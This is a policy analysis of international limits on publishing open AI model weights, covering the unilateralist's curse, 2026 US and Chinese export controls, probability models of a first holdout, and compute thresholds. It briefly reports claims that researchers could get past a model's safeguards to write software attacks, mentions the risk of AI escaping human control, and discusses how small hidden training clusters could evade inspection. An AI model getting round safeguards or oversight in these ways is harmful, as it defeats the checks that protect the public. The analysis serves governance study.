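The unilateralist's curse requires neither selfishness nor a general bias towards release, but a company that profits from publishing probably has both. If self-interest raised each actor's estimate of the value of release by half a standard deviation, a single actor would wrongly release 31% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84% of the time. Developers also read much of the same research, so their errors are partly shared, which brings the chance that at least one of five wrongly releases closer to the chance for a single actor.

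Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept the secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than the spread of the design would. They may have been right, but their decision alone was enough to end the secrecy that all four governments had maintained.

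Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This should help developers that have tested for different risks. But sharing takes time, some actors may not know about each other, and the evidence may be dangerous to spread. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

An actor can also correct for the curse on its own. If a developer finds that it is the only one in favour of release, it should take the others' reluctance as evidence that its own estimate is too high. Sensible bidders at an auction do something similar, because whoever wins has probably overestimated what the item is worth. In one version of the mathematical model, where the values of possible actions vary about as much as the errors in actors' estimates, an actor does best to go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54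 standard deviations when there are two actors, or one standard deviation when there are four. A well-meaning developer therefore needs to know roughly how many others could release a similar AI model.

The last remedy is to let the group decide and accept the result, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In the model, if the release is harmful by one standard deviation, a majority vote among five actors wrongly approves it only 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance of release when any one of them can go ahead alone.

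### When withholding is the mistake

Caution can also do harm, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have worked well in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but questions whether well-meaning people acting alone are the main danger there. That objection seems weaker for open weights, because many developers who release them sincerely believe they are doing good.

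*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes a more technical objection. It points out that the curse assumes people simply follow their own judgement, when a rational actor would allow for being the only one in favour. In its example, 15 actors each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and a wrongful release is exactly as bad as wrongful silence. A rational actor with a favourable impression then publishes only about 15% of the time, in case the others have good reasons for holding back. The same formulas give these results for the whole group:

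| Rule | A harmful release happens | A good release fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each actor allows for being the only one in favour | 43% | 18% |
| The group takes a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Individual caution more than halves the chance of a harmful release, but it also prevents nearly a fifth of good ones. The vote does much better on both counts because it uses everyone's information.

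The model treats wrongly withholding and wrongly releasing as equally bad, which they probably aren't for AI weights. A developer that wrongly withholds weights can publish them later, although researchers and poorer users lose the benefits in the meantime. Nobody can undo a wrongful release. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for publishing, but it does not justify letting every participant block a release.

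Bostrom and colleagues show that a veto produces the same curse in reverse. Suppose five developers agree to publish powerful models only when all five consent, and one release would be beneficial by one standard deviation. Each developer would wrongly object 16% of the time, so at least one would block the release 58% of the time. An agreement that blocked too many good releases would also give its members a reason to leave.

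If only developers with a frontier model can vote on a release, the vote excludes everyone else the release would affect, and organisations that decided such models were too dangerous to build. It is also unclear whether a developer that would ignore an unfavourable result should get a vote.

Companies in one country could instead defer to its laws, so that a single decision would apply to all of them. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that the same problem would then arise among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of a release is the most likely to allow it.

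## Counting states instead of organisations

Governments would be the parties to any international agreement to limit open-weight releases. A treaty binds the states that join it, and those states pass laws that bind people and companies under their authority. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to ban individuals and companies from doing what it forbids states to do. If governments could control model weights in the same way, there might be far fewer independent decisions about release than there are developers.

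Most of the capable developers are under the jurisdiction of the American or Chinese government. Of the sixteen organisations in the rough count for 10^25 FLOP, eight are American, six are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi. If the American and Chinese governments both agreed to restrict the release of weights, the restrictions would cover fourteen of the sixteen, provided that both governments could make their companies comply.

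### The effective number of deciders

The effective number of deciders is how many independent decisions about release there are once actors under common control or influence are grouped. Two labs count as one if their government decides for both. If it only influences them, they count as something between one and two. One way to measure this is to ask how many fully independent actors would produce the same chance of a release. If that chance is P, and each independent actor has propensity p, the effective number is

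**nₑ = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)**

Suppose there are thirty labs, fifteen in each of two states. If each lab decides independently and has a 5% chance of releasing its weights each year, the chance of at least one release in a year is 79%, as in the earlier example. If each state instead decides for all its labs, also with a 5% chance of choosing release, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

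Control is unlikely to be that complete. A lab might defy its government or find a loophole. With s states that each have a probability g of choosing release, and n labs that each have a probability r of slipping through anyway, the chance becomes

**P = 1 − (1 − g)^s × (1 − r)^n**

If each lab has a 1% chance of releasing its weights despite state control, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95² × 0.99³⁰, or about 33%. That is about the same risk as from eight independent labs with a 5% chance each, even though there are thirty labs.

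| Who decides | Chance of at least one release in a year | Effective number of deciders |
|---|---|---|
| 30 labs, each alone at 5% | 79% | 30 |
| 2 states at 5%, no lab slips through | 10% | 2 |
| 2 states at 5%, each lab slips through at 0.1% | 12% | About 3 |
| 2 states at 5%, each lab slips through at 1% | 33% | About 8 |
| 2 states at 5%, each lab slips through at 3% | 64% | About 20 |

In the 33% case, most of the risk comes from weak enforcement. If both states were certain to decide against a release, the chance of one would still be 26%, whereas with perfect enforcement it would be 10%. The number of labs therefore still matters when two governments make the main decisions, because each additional lab has to be supervised.

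The two-state example also leaves out France and Saudi Arabia. Using the rough count of sixteen organisations and four states, with the same 5% and 1%, the chance of a release is 31%, compared with 56% if all sixteen organisations decide alone. National programmes in other countries would raise the chance of a release further, since each new country adds a government as well as a developer.

Grouping labs by state does not change the average number of labs that publish. Thirty independent labs, each with a 5% chance of publishing in a given year, produce 1.5 releases a year on average. Two states, each with a 5% chance of choosing release and fifteen labs that all publish when it does, also average 1.5, but the releases come in rare bursts. Most years then pass without a release, which is an improvement for any limit that a single release can defeat.

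The two governments may not decide independently either. If both always made the same choice, the chance of a release under full control would be 5% instead of 10%, and the effective number of deciders would be one. An agreement between them would be meant to create this kind of dependence.

All this assumes that a government can decide for its labs. The United States and China both used export controls on AI models in 2026, which gives some evidence on whether they can.

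### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires only the company that receives it to get a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

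Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Its second letter included no such exemption for Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that both models were available again on 1 July.

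The legal basis was new and is open to challenge. The department relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing in part that the order exceeds the department's authority.

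Whatever a court decides, the order took a leading model away from all its users within days. The government also limited access to GPT-5.6 without an order, when OpenAI agreed to its request to release the model first to a small group of partners.

But both companies were selling access to closed models, and the same powers probably do not reach published weights. American export rules generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. The AI Diffusion Framework covered the weights of closed models above its compute threshold, but not weights that were already public. A licence requirement would also achieve little once people abroad had downloaded the files.

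The government has a better case before publication, while the weights are still private. Posting them online makes them available to foreigners, so a ban on exporting them would in effect be a ban on publishing them. The company could answer that the exclusion exists to let people publish. The Commerce Department could then try to narrow the exclusion, as it did in 2020 for files used to 3D-print guns. Those files stay under export control even when someone posts them online.

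A ban on publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge as well. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unclear whether the First Amendment also protects weights, which are trillions of numbers that no human can read. The United States can therefore probably delay a release, but a permanent ban would be much less vulnerable to legal challenge if Congress passed it.

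### Announcement No. 48

China began to build a more general system four months later. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). The announcement's requirement to register exports is already in force, but its list of export controls is still a draft.

The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 are in AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. For large models, the draft combines absolute and relative tests. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, takes the figures from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A licence would be necessary to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

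- its training took more than 10^26 FLOP;
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the figure of 2 trillion parameters. In July, Kimi K3 would have met the parameter and rank conditions but probably not the compute condition. The extra conditions make the rule harder to avoid through efficient training, but the top-ten condition is awkward to apply because ranks can change within weeks.

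The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Chinese law uses these terms for data that could harm national security if it leaked. Other items would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

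The draft treats open-weight releases leniently. In answers to reporters, a spokesperson for the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source AI technology, so developers could in practice publish almost as soon as they had filed. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, including Kimi K3. Selling access to a restricted model through an app or a programming interface would not count as an export either. Installing the model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export, but a company that used its own cloud there could get an automatic licence.

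The draft could therefore leave Chinese open-weight releases almost unchanged while giving the government a way to stop them later. A developer that needs a licence has to tell the ministry what it plans to publish, even if the ministry always approves. To start refusing, the ministry would only have to end automatic approval. The ban on AI that generates malicious code might let it act sooner against a single dangerous model, but it is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model that can also generate such code.

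Registration has applied since the day of the announcement and will continue until the final catalogue takes effect. A company has to register before it

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- licenses the technology for use abroad;
- passes ownership or control of the technology to a foreign entity;
- makes any other export for which the ministry demands registration.

The company gives the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. These details suit an ordinary sale better than an open-weight release, which has no fixed recipient or destination and usually no price. Companies also decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list, so the system depends heavily on their honesty.

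Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, according to Stan. If Yuyuan Tantian's report is right, registration is already partly a form of permission, although the announcement only requires companies to supply information.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final catalogue appeared to be public by early December. So the registration duty was still in force, but the licence requirement for the largest models had not yet taken effect.

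Few observers doubt that Beijing could stop a release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it can do so by legal or other means, and that officials must therefore have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Beijing does seem able to stop well-known companies that announce their models in advance, as Moonshot did with K3, but it is less certain that it could stop a small developer or a single employee. Neither government is publicly known to have stopped a planned open-weight release of a leading model, so the power that a limit would most depend on is untested in both countries.

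### Moving a company or a hard drive

A developer that dislikes its government's rules could move. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced an investigation into whether the deal complied with its technology export rules. The registration duty now explicitly covers such changes of control.

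A frontier lab is hard to move because it needs large data centres, hundreds of specialists and usually a government willing to let it buy chips. But releasing a model from another country only requires getting the weights there. K3's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, and an employee could publish them from a country that doesn't limit releases, even if the company stayed where it was.

Some Chinese developers may first produce their weights abroad. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese practitioners considered Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading ones, and that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class hardware, accessed through partners outside China. According to the ministry's answers, moving restricted technology out of China counts as a technology export. A developer could argue that weights produced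 in a foreign data centre were never moved out of China. The ministry could reply that the code and design were, and it would have many other ways to pressure a company whose owners and staff live in China.

Training abroad also gives other governments a chance to intervene. The country that hosts the data centre could refuse to let the weights leave, and the United States could cut off the supply of chips. These governments might stop a release that China allowed, but not if the developer had already copied the weights elsewhere.

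A treaty could close part of the gap by covering a state's citizens abroad as well as people on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to extend its criminal law in this way. A similar rule for weights would let a government prosecute an engineer who is its citizen and published them from another country, which should deter many people. Prosecution would not retrieve the files, so a state still has to prevent the release.

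Prevention depends on details that an outside government would struggle to check, such as who can copy the weights and how quickly officials learn of a plan to publish. A state may also enforce a limit strictly against foreign-owned companies and loosely against domestic companies it favours. The 1% chance of slipping through is an illustration, and the real figure could differ greatly between the two countries. The 1% also excludes theft and leaks.

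### Governments that favour release

A government can also have good reasons to want weights published. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that China has gone "all in" on open AI. Free models attract users around the world, whose improvements and feedback make the models better, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

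Open models also make up for some of China's shortage of chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a strategy in which developers abroad improve Chinese models and so partly offset American export controls. Webster adds that releases spread goodwill, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American rivals' high prices.

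"All in" is probably too strong. The commission's job is to warn Congress about China, and Chinese policy has been more ambivalent. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and then for security and control. Webster reads this as a tension the government has not yet resolved. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue. According to Asia Society, Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, even as press reports suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions. The October draft fits this ambivalence, since it created a control but exempted open releases from most of its effect.

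Cyberattacks are the most likely reason for Beijing to change its mind. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would persuade it, because the government already monitors the internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. Attacks on Chinese systems with a Chinese open model would threaten the government more directly. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026), in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, that as open models approach the abilities of Claude Mythos, "China may make the same calculation as the US". The commerce ministry's reasons for the draft include keeping tools for automated attacks away from criminals and other non-state groups.

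While Beijing favours release, grouping the Chinese labs under one government offers little protection. Suppose that the United States has a 5% chance of allowing a frontier release in a year and China has an 80% chance. With perfect control in both countries, the chance that at least one allows it is

**1 − 0.95 × 0.20 = 81%**

That is slightly higher than the 79% for thirty labs that decide independently, each with a 5% chance of releasing, even though only two governments are deciding. A government may allow a release that no lab then makes, so the chance that someone publishes would be somewhat lower. The difference would be small in China, where several start-ups already publish most of their flagship models.

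The American government could change its policy too. The administration that restricted Anthropic's models has also encouraged American companies to publish weights, and may want strong American open models to compete with Chinese ones. But American companies near the frontier mostly keep their best models closed, so American permission would probably lead to fewer releases than Chinese permission.

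### If Washington or Beijing refuses

If only two governments make the decision, an agreement is easier to negotiate, but each government has great power over the result. If one of thirty labs refuses to hold back, its government can threaten it with fines, deny it chips or arrest its managers, but no authority can do the same to the United States or China.

Each government also knows that the limit would be nearly useless unless it joins, so it can demand major concessions in return. Beijing might ask for an end to American chip controls, which Washington regards as one of its main advantages. Washington might ask for inspections of Chinese data centres, which Beijing would be reluctant to allow. Either could refuse to join for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

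The remaining government could still act at home, but its laws would not stop releases by the other country's labs. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that K3 reopened a debate in Washington over whether the United States should restrict open-weight models as it does advanced chips. A ban on Chinese models might keep law-abiding American companies from using them, but American criminals and people in other countries could still download the weights.

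If either government refused to block releases, the other would also have less reason to block them. If China kept publishing models near the frontier, American companies would lose users under an American ban, and the capability would still be public. Chinese officials could make the same argument about American releases. The two governments' decisions would still depend on each other, but in a way that made a release by both more likely.

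## The odds and timing of a first holdout under an agreement

Without an agreement there is little to forecast, because several companies already release open-weight models routinely, and such models trail the closed frontier by only about four months, on Epoch AI's average for early 2026. There can be a first holdout only once the main states have accepted a limit.

The United States and China are not close to an agreement to keep model weights private. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Wu mentions no limit on training or releasing models. But suppose the two governments did agree to keep the weights of models above some level of capability private, and most other countries joined. How long would it be before someone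 published such a model anyway?

### A rate instead of a single probability

The basic formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance of a release within one fixed period. A rate is more convenient for working out when the first release will come. Let h be the yearly rate at which each actor publishes, so that an actor that hasn't yet published does so in the next short interval dt with probability h × dt. Its chance of publishing within a year is 1 − e^(−h), which is almost equal to h when h is small. For example, a rate of 2% gives a yearly chance of 1.98%.

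If n actors decide independently, their rates add up to hn. The probability S that nobody has published yet then shrinks according to dS/dt = −hnS, which gives S = e^(−hnT) after T years. For a constant pool, therefore,

**P(release by time T) = 1 − e^(−hnT)**

If the pool grows at a continuous rate g, it contains n × e^(gt) actors at time t. Adding up their rates from the start until time T replaces hnT with a larger number:

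**P(release by time T) = 1 − exp(−h × n × (e^(gT) − 1) / g)**

The median wait is the time at which this probability reaches 50%. It is ln 2 / (hn) for a constant pool and ln(1 + g × ln 2 / (hn)) / g for a growing one.

Suppose 15 actors each have a release rate of 2% a year, for a total rate of 0.3 a year. If the number of actors stays constant, the chance of a release within three years is 59%, and the median wait is 2.3 years. If the number grows at 30% a year, it reaches about 37 by the end of the third year. The chance of a release within three years then rises to 77%, and the median wait falls to 1.8 years.

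The 15 is close to the rough count of organisations that could train a model with 10^25 FLOP today. The 30% is within the range implied by the forecast of 25 to 40 such organisations by the end of 2028. The 2% is a guess about how companies and governments would behave under an agreement that doesn't exist. The next table changes one input at a time from the growing case.

| Input | Range | Chance of a release within three years |
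|---|---|---|
| Rate per actor (h) | 0.2% to 10% | 14% to over 99% |
| Actors at the start (n) | 10 to 25 | 62% to 91% |
| Growth of the pool (g) | 0% to 50% a year | 59% to 88% |

The rate per actor, h, matters most. The formula depends only on the product of h and n, so the same proportional error in either has the same effect, but we can count developers to within a factor of about two, while h could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

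Using an average value for h doesn't solve this. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.2% or 10%. The chance of a release within three years is then the average of 14% and nearly 100%, or 57%. Putting the average rate of 5.1% into the formula would give 98%, which is far too pessimistic. Three years without a release would almost rule out the higher rate, so an agreement that survives its first few years is likely to last longer than anyone could reasonably have predicted at the start.

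The rate probably wouldn't stay constant. It might jump when a government changes, when a company is running out of money, or when one member suspects another of cheating. Including leaks from six closed labs, each at the illustrative 2% rate, would raise the three-year chance for the constant pool from 59% to 72%.

### Does the spread of capability make limits unworkable?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems people develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper recommends putting more effort into reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

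Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a stronger case against limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and inspections, and sometimes military force, but it was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are widely known and other states can match frontier models within months, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open weights and then perhaps on access to hosted models and the movement of researchers. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could also defeat a limit.

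Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why the restrictions would have to keep growing. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she imagines a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI resembles this world whenever the aim is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it.

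The most detailed reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats advanced chips as the missing bottleneck. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the memory they need. Governments could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

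The draft agreement limits training, which would prevent most new actors from developing a frontier model whose weights they could release. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility, and countries outside the agreement can't buy AI chips from members.

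Scher and colleagues agree with the sceptics that a partial agreement wouldn't last. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years. The draft therefore covers everyone and allows members to go beyond sanctions and disrupt a dangerous project.

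The draft restricts research because better training methods would make a secret run easier. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Today, 16 H100s working efficiently would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, which makes a secret run on an unmonitored cluster impractical. After three more years at that pace, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than a month. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan, and it supports Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that the restrictions would keep growing. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

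Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which parts of such plans fail first as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Controls on new chips hold up fairly well, because so few factories make them that every chip can be accounted for, whatever the threshold. Finding hidden chips is much harder. A data centre equivalent to about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can recognise. At 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure for detection rests on a single open study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that deliberately hid its chips might conceal a larger cluster.

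The two sides are partly discussing different things. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that there is no bottleneck for copying or running a published model, but training one near the frontier still requires chips that very few factories can make. They base their estimate that restrictions gain a few months at most on today's gap between open and closed models. Chinese companies are currently free to publish, so that gap is a poor guide to how long a limit that Beijing enforced would last. Toner accepts that export controls can reduce the number of actors able to build the largest clusters. Her argument is about misuse and excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which is Scher and colleagues' main concern.

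Nobody seems to know how many capable actors would be too many. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how much proliferation would make it infeasible to halt AI development. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few actors have the relevant capability. If the annual rate is 2% per actor and the number of actors stays fixed, the median wait for a first holdout is about seven years with five actors, two years with 17 and one year with 35. An agreement wouldn't suddenly stop working at a particular number of actors, but one with dozens would need a much lower rate to last.

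### Delay as a measure of success

It is fairer to judge a limit by how long it delays a release, and by what people do with that time, than by whether anyone ever breaks it. Almost any limit will eventually be broken. In the growing example, the chance of a release within ten years is practically 100%.

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During it, governments could stockpile protective equipment and help power companies and hospitals improve their security. She favours modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed for months or years. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which would lengthen the buffer by letting preparations start earlier. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

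By this measure, the limit in the example helps a lot, even though the agreement will almost certainly fail in the end. The median wait in the growing case is 21 months, about five times the present four-month lag. If defenders needed two years to prepare, they would finish before the first release 44% of the time. Halving each actor's rate would raise that to 66%, and cutting the rate to a tenth would raise it to 92%.

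A delay is useful only if defenders use it, and Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make societies more resilient as uneven. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate, while a single executive order can restrict AI companies. A government might therefore impose the restriction, feel safer and neglect resilience. When the restriction failed, the damage would be greater than if defenders had been able to learn from a series of smaller releases. This seems the best argument against relying on delay, and an agreement could partly answer it by requiring its members to fund defences.

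Some dangers may have no adequate defence. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example, and argue that even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while. They want a halt that could last for decades. To keep the chance of a release below 10% for 20 years with a constant pool of 15 actors, each actor's yearly chance of releasing would have to be no more than about 0.035%, or one in 2,800. If the pool kept growing at 30% a year, it would contain about 6,000 actors by the end, and the yearly chance would have to be roughly one in 190,000, which no treaty could plausibly achieve. A limit meant to last for decades therefore has to stop the pool from growing, though growth matters little if the aim is to gain two years.

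### Fewer actors, lower rates or slower growth

The next table compares what different changes would achieve in the example with 15 actors, a 2% rate and 30% growth.

| Change | Release within three years | Release within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | Nearly 100% | 1.8 years |
| Growth halved | 68% | Over 99% | 2.0 years |
| No growth | 59% | 95% | 2.3 years |
| Half as many actors, or half the rate | 52% | Over 99% | 2.9 years |
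| A tenth of the rate | 14% | 85% | 6.9 years |
| A tenth of the rate and no growth | 9% | 26% | 23 years |

Slowing growth in the number of actors does little in the short run. Even freezing the pool on the first day lowers the three-year chance of a release less than halving the rate at which each actor publishes. Growth becomes important later, once an agreement has made each actor very reluctant to publish. If each actor publishes at a tenth of the original rate, stopping growth lowers the ten-year chance of a release from 85% to 26%.

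Halving the number of actors has the same effect as halving the rate, but it is much harder to do. Developers keep their know-how even when they merge, so a government would have to take a developer's weights into custody or shut it down, at great expense. The most radical proposals would let only one organisation build the largest models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several, including a joint laboratory for all models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. That would reduce the number of actors to one for new models, but all the participating countries would have to trust the laboratory's security.

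There is more room to lower the rate, because the actors most likely to publish are far above the average. The low end of the earlier estimate for Chinese start-ups without an agreement was an 80% chance of publishing within a year, which is a rate of 1.6 a year. One company that continued at that rate would contribute more than five times the risk of all 15 actors in the example combined. Getting that company down to 2% matters more than anything else in the table. It would probably take a combination of Chinese law, some compensation for the lost business and a credible threat of punishment.

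Slowing growth in the number of actors able to train frontier models would mean controlling chips and keeping research secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends securing AI developers' current algorithms and data. As a second line of defence, it also recommends preventing the spread of models that can automate AI research, since someone with such a model and enough unmonitored chips could continue the restricted work. Releasing such a model would therefore both break the limit and help other actors catch up.

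These measures can also work against each other. Denying chips to countries outside an agreement slows growth and gives them a reason to join, but a country that stays out has less to lose by publishing model weights. Keeping methods secret protects a few companies' lead, so their competitors may come to see the agreement as a way to exclude them.

If the pool keeps growing, each actor's chance of publishing has to keep falling just to stop the overall risk from rising. With 30% annual growth, that chance would have to fall by about a quarter every year. It would be unwise to count on improvement at that pace, although agreements sometimes get stronger as members build habits of compliance.

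### Where to set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a stated level of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil recommended 10^24 in *Taking control* (2023), partly because the vast majority of AI development needed far less. By 2025, a proposal led by Miotti had put the ban at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

A lower threshold covers more models but also creates more potential holdouts. At 10^26 FLOP, the pool would include the leading American companies and perhaps a few others. At 10^24, it would also include national programmes in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Japan. Suppose lowering the threshold increased the pool from 8 actors to 50, with no later growth, and each actor had a 2% chance per year of violating the agreement. The chance of at least one violation within three years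 would rise from 38% to 95%.

That comparison makes the lower threshold look worse than it is. Most of the additional violations would involve weaker models, which the higher threshold would allow developers to release. Lowering the threshold doesn't by itself make anyone more likely to publish a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. But it could do so indirectly if people saw frequent small violations and concluded that breaking the rule had no consequences, or if governments refused to join because the rule would close down their national programmes.

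The threshold also determines how small a hidden project an inspector has to find. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 uses less precise arithmetic than in the European Commission's example, which makes it twice as fast. At that speed, the chips would need the following times to finish a run:

| Hidden cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years | Over 300 years |
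| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |

A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP could rely largely on satellites, because a cluster too small for them to spot would take years to exceed that limit. A ban at 10^24 would require inspectors to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because it leaves a margin for better training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer that stays under 10^24 would take about four years to match what 10^26 achieves today, compared with about two years under a cap of 10^25.

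A threshold of 10^24 is too low to be useful if the agreement limits only release. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, which probably took more than ten times as much compute to train, and Scher and colleagues would only try to prevent large improvements to such models. A release limit makes more sense if it starts somewhat above the compute used to train the best open model. It would then take away little that people already have, and there would be fewer potential holdouts.

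A fixed compute limit becomes outdated wherever it is set. A limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 within three years to keep covering the same capability. But to cover a similar number of developers, it would have to rise with the largest training runs, which grow almost a hundredfold over the same period in Epoch AI's median projection.
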